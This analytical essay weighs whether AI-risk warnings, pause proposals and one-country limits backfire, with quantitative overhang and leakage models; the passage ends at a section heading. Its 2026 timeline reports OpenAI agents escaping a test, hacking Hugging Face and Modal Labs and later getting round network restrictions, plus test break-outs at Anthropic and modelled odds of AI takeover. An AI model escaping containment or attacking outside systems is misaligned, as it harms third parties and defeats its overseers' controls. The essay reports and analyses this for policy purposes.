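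Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", meaning the need to build the technology in the right way. Before leaving, he had led OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so this unusually worried group had advanced the field before starting its own company.

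Anthropic tried at first not to speed up AI development. It trained an early version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown the public what such a model could do. Its position has since changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but still defends the race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Nobody outside has measured this effect.

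The founders' words show that fear of AI, and of the people building it, helped create two of the leading labs and finance a third. To show that the warnings backfired, a critic would also need to know what would have happened without those labs.

### Would others have built the same systems?

Large companies were investing in AI well before most of these warnings reached a wide audience. In 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the young DeepMind bid against each other for a three-person company founded by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, and Google won with $44m. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google also had its own conversational language model, LaMDA, so it would very probably have released a chatbot eventually even without OpenAI.

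Without OpenAI, the chatbot race would plausibly have started later. Nobody can say whether the difference was six months or several years, because another start-up might have taken OpenAI's place.

Even if a lab is known to have brought a dangerous ability forward, it has done net harm only if the lost preparation time would have reduced the risk by more than the lab's own safety work does. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, a lab that brought those abilities forward by a year would need to do a great deal of safety work to justify its founding.

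Amodei answers that a year is worth more now than it used to be. He compares studying the risks on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If early labs only made such weak models arrive sooner, researchers lost little useful time. But governments also had fewer years to write laws, and that time would have been useful however weak the models were.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

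In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Musk, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Amodei and Altman did not sign, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports.

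No leading lab announced a pause after an open letter in March 2023 called for one of at least six months. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so he was probably describing an existing plan rather than responding to it. In May, Google said it was training its next model, Gemini. No model on the market clearly surpassed GPT-4 during those six months, mainly because OpenAI's competitors were still catching up.

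Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter, so the letter cannot have given him the idea. It didn't hold him back either, as xAI released its first chatbot that November.

Some critics thought the letter gave AI free publicity. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who study the harms of existing AI, argued that it distracted from those harms and criticized its "fearmongering and AI hype". Investment in AI grew quickly that year, but there is no sign that the letter made any developer go faster. ChatGPT had already advertised the technology to a far larger audience, and Microsoft had announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January, two months before the letter. There is also little sign that the letter slowed any developer.

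### Expensive money and departing staff

Campaigners sometimes try to hurt a company financially by asking investors to sell its shares or customers to leave. The best evidence that this can make a harmful company more harmful comes from research on pollution. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022), Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue studied how large companies' greenhouse gas emissions, relative to their revenue, responded to changes in the *cost of capital*, the return that investors and lenders demand. The heaviest polluters polluted more when their cost of capital rose, while companies that were already clean barely changed their emissions when it fell, since a company such as an insurer has few emissions to cut.

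The likely reason is that a cleaner factory costs money now and pays off later. A $100m plant upgrade might return $180m in ten years. At 5% interest, that return is worth about $110m today, so the upgrade is a good investment. At 10%, it is worth only $69m, so the company keeps running the old plant for quick cash.

Much of an AI company's safety research similarly pays off late, if at all, so a developer short of money might cut it first and rush a product out to raise revenue. But unlike a polluter, which can keep polluting with a factory it already owns, a developer needs huge new investments to train stronger models. Making it more expensive for AI companies to raise money would also slow that training, which might matter more than the lost safety research. No study has measured which effect is larger.

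Customers have so far had little chance to punish a developer for being careful, and one boycott rewarded a careful developer. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal in February 2026, some users deleted ChatGPT in protest, and Claude, whose developer had refused the contract term, rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

Staff departures are more worrying because safety-minded employees are the most likely to leave. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 100 of them especially careful, and a campaign persuades 30% of the careful ones to resign but only 2% of the others. The lab loses about 5% of its staff, which may slow it a little. But the share of careful employees falls from 10% to 7.4%, so anyone who objects to a risky decision has fewer allies.

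The effect of resignations depends as much on who leaves as on how many do. Jacob Coxon, the most prominent researcher to resign in 2026, worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Anthropic therefore lost someone who made its models stronger. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Several safety researchers had left major labs in the preceding months, according to Bloomberg's Ghaffary and Metz in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. Their exits better fit the worry that resignations make labs less careful, though nobody has shown that this happened at any lab.

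### Radicals, moderates and money

A movement's radicals can increase support for its moderates instead of discrediting them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change, alongside a second group that was either moderate or radical. The description of the first group stayed the same, but participants supported it more when the second group was radical, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison.

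Radical tactics, such as damaging property, produced this effect, but radical goals did not. If the result carries over to AI, one group's demand for a worldwide ban on superintelligence would not by itself make another group that wants audits look moderate.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found in six experiments that people supported a movement less when its members used radical tactics such as blocking roads or vandalising property. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway, and found that those who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. None of these studies concerned AI, and all measured the opinions of ordinary people, who have less influence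 over a bill than legislators and donors do.

Donors have responded to the push for AI rules by funding political groups. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a US political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100m. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own super PACs. Donors have also funded the other side, including $20m that Anthropic gave in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

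Supporters of regulation disagree about how much of a threat the AI industry's political spending poses. In October 2025 Dean Ball and the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued that the spending would weaken safety advocates over time, so advocates should quickly give up state laws in exchange for a federal one. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* replied that the threat was overstated. It cited Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had a fearsome reputation despite only weak evidence that it had swung elections. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws had also failed to find 50 votes in the Senate.

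California, New York and Illinois adopted their laws despite the spending. Opponents may have weakened those laws, but that would only reduce what the campaigners gained, because the United States had almost no binding law on frontier models before the campaigns. The clearest way for this opposition to leave people less protected than if nobody had campaigned would be a federal law that barred states from regulating AI and set no rules of its own.

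### Warnings and incidents in 2026

Warnings about AI reached their largest audience yet in the summer and autumn of 2026, when developers also had reasons for caution from their own systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June | Anthropic writes that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI | Warning |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs | Incident |
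| Late July | More than 1,000 AI company employees sign a letter on pacing AI | Warning |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | Slowdown |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Warning |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress | Warning |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent gets round its network restrictions, and OpenAI pauses again | Incident and slowdown |

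The 1,224 signatories of the July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so the request was more modest than many headlines implied. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders, according to CNN's Gold in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Some of the people putting pressure on AI companies were therefore also running them.

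OpenAI's first pause can't have been a response to the letter. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it restricted its models' work in research clusters "immediately following" the July incident, which it disclosed about a week before the letter came out. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The August statement adds a second reason, early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It mentions neither the letter nor any campaign.

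These explanations deserve some suspicion, because a company would rather credit its own vigilance than its critics, but OpenAI's actions fit them. It isolated risky work from the internet, kept many Astra tasks on hold until they met a higher security standard, and set up monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. These measures address faults that the July incident exposed, and a company that wanted only to quieten the public could have done something less demanding.

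The September pause has an even clearer cause. OpenAI said it stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models because an agent had exposed a gap in its network controls (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI made after July had not been enough.

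Coxon's post is a better test of public pressure, since it came with no new incident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. That made it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. The post drew more than 150 million views within days. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its work, perhaps together with other labs, and four days after the post Amodei published his essay.

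Altman and Amodei were probably already moving towards supporting a slowdown. Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary slowdowns before Coxon resigned, in a passage that *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted on 6 September. Amodei attributed his change of mind to the speed-up in AI research since about the summer and to the Hugging Face incident. Campaigners had been asking for a slowdown since 2023 without persuading him. Coxon may have affected the timing of the essay, but there is no evidence that he caused the shift.

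The incidents also helped the warnings spread. Fortune (2026) notes that people more senior than Coxon had made much the same argument at least four times since 2023, but none had reached as many people. Readers in September knew that AI agents had just broken into a real company. Without that, his post might have drawn no more attention than other resignations.

Public pressure most plausibly influenced the promises that covered the whole industry. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised the same that day. The White House Accord followed on 29 September, with promises of outside checks even from companies that had disclosed no break-out, such as Nvidia. Widespread alarm could explain why six companies signed, whereas an accident at one company does not, but the White House also had its own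 reasons for wanting an agreement.

Government action had also slowed some releases before the letter. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Officials and OpenAI's own runaway agents caused some of that summer's delays, so not all of them can be credited to campaigners.

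### Twice the speed

On 5 November METR published an estimate that, as of October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, even apart from Anthropic's redactions, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Scores on a collection of benchmarks gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passages that thezvi quotes.

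The warnings may have failed to slow Anthropic, but the dates don't support the idea that they spurred it on. In April 2026, three months before the employees' letter, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration across the field on three of four measures. METR rules out faster growth in training compute and attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, which is unrelated to campaigns.

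METR's figure can't show that the warnings failed either. It averages progress over about a year, and Amodei's call to slow down came only about seven weeks before METR stopped collecting data. If Anthropic had slowed by a quarter for the last six weeks of that year, the average would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.84, a change far too small to detect.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It had also had test break-outs, though less serious ones than OpenAI's, and paused some evaluations in response, PBS reports. Both companies faced the same letter and the same viral post, but OpenAI, which had the worse incidents, made the larger cuts to training. This compares only two companies, and Anthropic might have trained even more without the pressure, but it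 suggests that incidents slowed developers more than warnings did.

Some research continued even when the largest training runs slowed. By mid-August, while OpenAI's biggest run was on hold, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on AI agents, according to OpenAI. Someone checking whether a company has slowed would have to look at this work as well as the training runs it announces.

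Amodei's second essay, published after METR's report, proposes a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Others argue that a pause would itself be dangerous.

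## Would a pause be followed by a more dangerous jump?

Some opponents of a pause think it would leave the world in more danger than steady progress, even if every country joined. Their main reason is *overhang*, unused potential for progress that builds up during a pause and that developers can use quickly when it ends. The argument has five steps:

1. Governments stop developers from training stronger models, but chips keep improving and researchers keep finding better training methods.
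2. Each year of the pause widens the gap between the models that exist and the models developers could build.
3. The pause ends, perhaps abruptly, after an election or because somebody broke the agreement.
4. Developers put the new chips and methods to use all at once, and years of progress arrive in months.
5. Safety researchers and governments have less time to study each generation of models and correct mistakes before the next one appears.

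Between 2006 and 2021, the chip performance a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much performance at the end of a ten-year pause as at the start.

Overhang might also make a pause hard to end. The longer it lasts, the bigger the jump governments would risk by lifting it, so they may keep extending it. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. But a permanent pause wouldn't produce a jump, so opponents can't argue that the same pause would both last forever and lead to one.

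### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an overhang, which would show up as a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then a burst of growth back to the trend. The search found no good example.

The closest case to a pause followed by a jump was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, record speeds rose very fast for two years, but they never quite reached the old trend and then stalled again. The graph of progress in fibre-optic cables fit the pattern better, but that pause was technical, because the next generation of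 cables needed three changes at once.

The LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* included another possible example of overhang, the US Navy between the world wars. Its growth probably reflected how much the country chose to spend on ships, and the other great powers' navies did not grow in the same way.

The lack of examples among several hundred graphs is weaker evidence than it sounds. The search could only find an overhang where something outside a technology had paused it while its main input kept improving, and few technologies have been through that.

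AI Impacts offers more useful explanations, because we can check whether they apply to AI. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. Biologists halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for example, and the guidelines that replaced the halt a year later were stricter than the rules before it. A ban also drives away investors and, more slowly, skilled people, who may not return at once. And it reduces demand for whatever the technology uses. AI developers are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause could slow improvements in chips, whereas jet engines kept improving without demand from racing cars, which account for almost none of the market.

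### Would the chips keep coming?

A reader of AI Impacts objected that computing power may be the bottleneck for AI, and that it will keep getting cheaper even during a pause on frontier models. Whether this is right depends on the terms of the pause. If companies can still sell access to their existing models, they will keep buying chips to serve customers, and the overhang will grow. A pause that also stopped companies from building data centres would limit the overhang, but it would cost the industry much more.

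In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht, the policy researcher who had urged safety advocates to trade state laws for a federal one, called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in *Press Play To Continue*. Leicht argued that AI was developing under fairly good conditions, since developers had little unused computing power, several companies were competing, and democracies controlled the supply of chips. In Leicht's view, a pause would scare off investors, and the next attempt to build advanced AI might begin under worse conditions, perhaps with methods that need fewer chips and are harder to monitor.

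One critic replied that the purpose of a pause is to gain time to improve the situation, and that Leicht was treating it like a new roll of the dice. The critic also thought overhang mattered little compared with the acceleration that would come when AI takes over AI research.

Leicht and the critic also disagree about the politics. Leicht expects that any pause that passes will bind only one country and won't limit internal deployment. The critic expects national security officials to fight a one-country pause and push for an international one. The Sanders bill falls in between, because it would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections.

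Leicht's point about unused computing power describes the situation before a pause, which a badly designed pause would change. A moratorium on data centres would do more to prevent that change than a ban on training alone, but researchers could still find better methods, so some overhang would build up anyway.

### Four options for slowing down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, about a week after AI company employees published their letter on pacing. It sets out four options for the US government:

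- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.
- **Compute floors.** At least 70% of computing power would go to customers and 25% to safety research, for example, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety work, which removes most of the reason to disguise capability research as safety research.
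- **Older models for AI research.** Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier, for example.
- **A risk ceiling.** Independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% a month.

The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, then move to the second or third option, and introduce the risk ceiling once assessors were ready. It warns that companies might stockpile training data during the pause, which would add to the overhang.

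Gan's race model takes its 18 months and 75% chance of catastrophe from this proposal, where both are illustrative guesses. They describe full-speed progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything, and catastrophe means an irreversible AI takeover. A good risk-ceiling system could cut the chance of takeover to about 40%. If the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up.

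### A one-year pause in numbers

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out what these guesses imply. Computing power again doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year.

One unit is the research a lab does in a month at its starting speed. Because its speed keeps rising, a lab that never pauses does about 32 units in 18 months, which completes the climb. A lab that first pauses for a year restarts at twice the starting speed and does the same 32 units in about 11.2 months. It finishes 23.2 months after the start, so a 12-month pause delays the end by only 5.2 months. In Gan's model, better AI systems also speed up research, but equally on both paths, so this doesn't affect the comparison.

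The table applies the same formula to longer pauses. Gan puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the climb.

| Pause | Research speed at restart | Time for the whole climb | Time for the second half | Delay in finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 18 months | 2.9 months | None |
| 1 year | 2 | 11.2 months | 2.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 2 years | 4 | 6.5 months | 1.4 months | 12.5 months |
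| 5 years | 32 | 1 month | 1 week | 43 months |

On these assumptions, opponents of a pause are right that the restart would be fast. After a five-year pause, people would have a week to cope with changes that would otherwise have taken almost three months. But a lab that pauses never gets ahead of where it would have been without the pause. It finishes later in every row, and the delay grows with the length of the pause.

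The last row also assumes that companies keep adding chips at the old rate during a five-year ban on training better models, and end up with about 1,000 times as much computing power as they started with. If computing power stopped growing, the climb would take 18 months whenever it began.

The AI Futures Project's longer-term plan would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement dissolved. Its plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to discourage countries from leaving.

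Overhang can also make an agreement more likely to break down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind the leader when both pause. If it secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after two years of growth in computing power, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have less time to detect the breach and respond. In Gan's main example, both countries would choose to keep the agreement for only about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

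### Danger from waiting and danger from progress

Finishing later helps only if someone uses the time well. Gan's model has two sources of danger. *State hazard* is the danger of having an AI model of a given ability in use, and it accumulates every month. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger AI model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. It accumulates with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes.

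Step hazard, the risk from each advance in capability, stops during a pause, but the lab still has to take the same steps afterwards. State hazard, the risk from remaining at a given level of capability, continues throughout the pause. So if safety researchers learn nothing in that time and the lab then resumes advancing at its old pace, the pause can only add danger.

If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386. A year of waiting with the weak model at the start of the climb adds only 0.028 to H, which raises the chance to 75.7%. Waiting near the end would be far more dangerous, because the strongest model has a state hazard of 0.6 a month, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month.

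In Gan's main scenario, safety researchers do learn. Each month of ordinary safety research, with 5% of the lab's computing power, removes 8.3% of the danger still to come, so about 36% is left after 12 months. If the lab then climbs at its old pace, H falls from 1.386 to 0.511, including 0.018 from the year of waiting, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Gan chose the 8.3% to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimate, so this result doesn't confirm that estimate.

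A short pause lowers the total hazard if a month of safety research removes more hazard than a month of waiting adds. The research removes a fixed share of the hazard still ahead. At the start of the climb, that amounts to about 0.119, while waiting adds 0.002, so a pause would be worthwhile even if safety research were only a fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes. As the climb continues, less hazard lies ahead and waiting becomes more dangerous. From about month 16, a pause with ordinary safety research raises the total hazard.

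Opponents of a pause also argue that safety researchers need strong models to study, and that they made little progress before such models existed. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb, and that half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. Under these assumptions, the best time for a one-year pause moves from the start to about month 9. But waiting reduces the risk only slightly. If the pause gives the lab's research computing power to safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 27% when it begins at month 9, compared with 30% when it begins immediately.

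Timing matters more for the AI Futures Project's other options. The next table shows how each option changes a 75% chance of catastrophe when Gan adjusts the option to cause exactly one year of delay.

| Option | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | A quarter as productive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | −12 points | −6 points |
| Compute floors | −59 points | −15 points |
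| Older models for AI research | −7 points | +12 points |
| Risk ceiling | −11 points | +25 points |

If safety research is weak, the last two options backfire. They cause most of their delay late in the climb, so the lab spends extra months with dangerous models and learns little in that time. A ceiling on the monthly risk can therefore raise the total risk, because the lower monthly risk lasts for many more months.

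The AI Futures Project prefers a late delay because it expects smarter AI to be much more useful for safety research. If Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive during the climb, the risk ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe by 65 percentage points, more than any other option. So the ranking of the options depends on how productive safety research is at each stage.

### Learn, then replay

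Under a policy Gan calls *learn-then-replay*, the lab does only safety research during a one-year pause, then follows its original path exactly a year late. After the pause, it has four times as much computing power as it started with, so following that path takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The computing power that would have caused the jump is free for safety research or customers.

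If the lab puts all of its computing power into safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 2%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the lab instead pauses for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its computing power, they lose about 4% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly hazard will stay under a ceiling and that no stage of the climb will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival cannot catch up. Gan's condition for keeping both promises starts from the last and most dangerous model. Without any safety research, its state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, which is close to 1.6% a month for each of three companies. To reach the ceiling, researchers have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with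 all the lab's computing power, so they need at least 17.2 months.

The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for the climb and 12 of delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short for any policy to keep both promises. Learn-then-replay keeps both if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any policy would keep both.

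The result depends on how well early lessons carry over to stronger models. If half of what researchers learn loses its value as models get stronger, learn-then-replay requires safety research to be 7% more productive than Gan assumes. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so a regulator could not honestly make both promises today.

### What decides whether a pause helps

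The last table uses Gan's equations to compare two ways of restarting after a one-year pause at the beginning of the climb. Computing power grows throughout. The figures show the chance of catastrophe, which is 75% without a pause.

| Safety research | Restart at top speed | Restart at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaches nothing | 70% | 76% |
| Ordinary effort, during and after the pause | 52% | 40% |
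| Ordinary effort, plus the lab's research computing power during the pause | 20% | 15% |

The benefit of the pause depends more on what researchers learn than on how fast the lab restarts. With ordinary effort, a fast restart loses about a third of that benefit, because the lab finishes sooner and gives up almost seven months of safety research. People are still much safer than if there had been no pause.

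In the top row, the fast restart is safer because the lab spends less time with dangerous models. This result depends on Gan's assumption that a step is equally dangerous however quickly a lab takes it. According to the overhang argument, quick steps are more dangerous because people have less time to notice mistakes. If that is right, the figures for a restart at top speed are too low.

The pause with ordinary safety research would backfire only if the fast restart made each step at least about 2.6 times as dangerous. An increase that large seems unlikely, because in the second half of the climb the lab would advance only about 40% faster than it would have without a pause. After a five-year pause it would advance around 12 times as fast, and nobody has experience that shows how much more dangerous that is.

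Governments can plan for a slow restart. The AI Futures Project intends another limit to follow its pause immediately, and a rule that left only 5% of computing power for capability research would prevent a sudden jump. The restart is hardest to control if the pause ends because someone broke it, since every other developer then has a reason to use all its computing power.

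## Do limits on some developers hand the lead to less careful ones?

Most proposed limits on AI would bind only some of the world's developers, so AI work could shift to developers in other countries. This shift is called *leakage*. If the United States restricted AI training, for example, some researchers, investors and customers might move to places with looser rules.

The *leakage rate* is the share of the stopped activity that restarts abroad. If a limit ends 100 projects that each carry one unit of risk, and 20 of them restart in another country, the leakage rate is 20%. If those 20 are as dangerous as before, the limit removes 80 units of risk. If they are three times as dangerous, they carry 60 units and the limit still removes 40. The limit raises total risk only if they are more than five times as dangerous. In general, leakage makes a limit backfire when the leakage rate, multiplied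 by how many times more dangerous the work is abroad than it was at home, is more than 1.

| Leakage rate | How dangerous the work abroad must be for the limit to backfire |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | More than 10 times as dangerous as at home |
| 20% | More than 5 times |
| 50% | More than twice |
| 100% | Any more dangerous at all |

The rate can also be negative. If foreign developers make progress by copying the developers under the limit, they will slow down too.

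### Carbon and satellites

Climate economists have studied leakage most closely. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so leakage makes a climate policy backfire only if the rate is above 100%, meaning that emissions rise elsewhere by more than the policy cuts them. Branger and Quirion (2014) collected 25 studies, mostly simulations, and found an average leakage rate of 14% for policies without a border tax, with most estimates between 5% and 25%. Babiker's 2005 simulation reached 130% under some assumptions about how heavy industry competes.

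Studies of real policies have reached different results. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) followed the emissions of 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014 and found no sign that the EU's carbon market had moved emissions out of Europe. Carbon prices were low for much of that time, so companies had little reason to move. Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) estimated that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but that emissions from everything they consumed, including imports, did not fall. That implies leakage close to 100%, enough to cancel the benefit but not to reverse it. Imports from China were growing quickly in the same years for other reasons, which makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate.

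People who warn about leakage in technology often cite American satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and US companies helped investigate. Congress worried that their advice would improve Chinese missiles, and from 1999 it put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons. A European manufacturer then began selling satellites advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched one in 2007. According to the US industry's trade association, the American share of satellite exports fell from about three-quarters in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005. Most commercial satellites returned to ordinary export rules in 2014, though not for sales to China.

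The rules probably cost American companies some sales, but the trade association's comparison exaggerates the effect. It starts four years before the rules changed and includes the collapse in telecoms investment after 2000. The European satellites also turned out to contain American parts that should have had licences, and the manufacturer stopped advertising them as free of controlled parts in 2013. More importantly, Congress was trying to keep China from getting better missiles, so a critic who says the rules backfired would need evidence that they left China with better missiles, not just that American companies lost sales.

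### The careful obey and the careless race

In October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, wrote that he would pause AI worldwide if the decision were his. He was less sure about a partial pause, because researchers might move to countries that had not paused. If the rules relied on trust, the people most worried about AI might stop working on it while the least worried raced ahead, and less safety work would then accompany each advance in capability.

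The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, also from 2023, tells a more extreme version as a short story, meant to illustrate a pattern rather than to forecast events. After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its AI labs. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and China and other countries carry on. Within one to four years AI is as advanced as before, but the work now happens in the countries least concerned about safety. Safety researchers in America have spent that time studying systems too weak for them to learn anything useful.

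Karnofsky thought some one-country limits could help. He guessed that a US law against training models beyond the current state of the art would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no progress abroad, because it would show other governments how serious the danger was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it.

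There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on safety. Anthropic got a C+, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI each got an F. But the grades depend heavily on what companies publish, and nobody can convert them into the multiples in the table above.

The story also depends on other countries reaching the frontier without American labs to follow. That part is easier to check.

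### How much followers copy

Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models. One method is *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can do this without stealing the stronger model's weights, and that other Chinese developers can then distil the resulting model in turn.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much distillation, or copying answers from American models, helps Chinese developers. American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training, which should give them a lead of about 13 months without distillation. Their actual lead is about 6.5 months, so distillation closes about half the gap.

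Gan reaches a similar conclusion from the AI Futures Project's guess that China would take a year to catch up if American developers halted. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace would catch a halted leader in six months if it held its speed. If it takes 12 months instead, it must be slowing down as less remains to copy. In Gan's main calculation, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from copying. A simpler version gives 58% for an eight-month lead and 94% for a four-month lead. The accuracy of all these percentages depends on the one-year guess.

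If followers depend this much on the frontier, a limit on American developers would slow Chinese ones too, at least for a while. The AI Futures Project adds that American companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. If the United States races ahead, China might therefore have the strongest models soon after they are built. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead.

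A slow leader can still make the world more dangerous. Gan simulates a leader that adopts one of the AI Futures Project's options while the follower keeps going at full speed and learns about safety half as fast. The percentages show the chance of a catastrophe in either country.

| Leader's policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere | If the follower stays dangerous until it finishes too |
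| --- | --- | --- |
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Counting only the leader's own models, the risk ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But most of its delay comes late, which gives the follower time to catch up with less safety knowledge. In the first column, the follower causes 13 percentage points of the risk in a race and 47 under the ceiling. The limit backfires in this example even though no activity has moved abroad, because the follower spends longer at a dangerous level before anyone finishes.

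The leader also needs a research share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead until it finishes. At 0.06%, the share that was best for labs under a common rule, a foreign follower would overtake it in about 14 months.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

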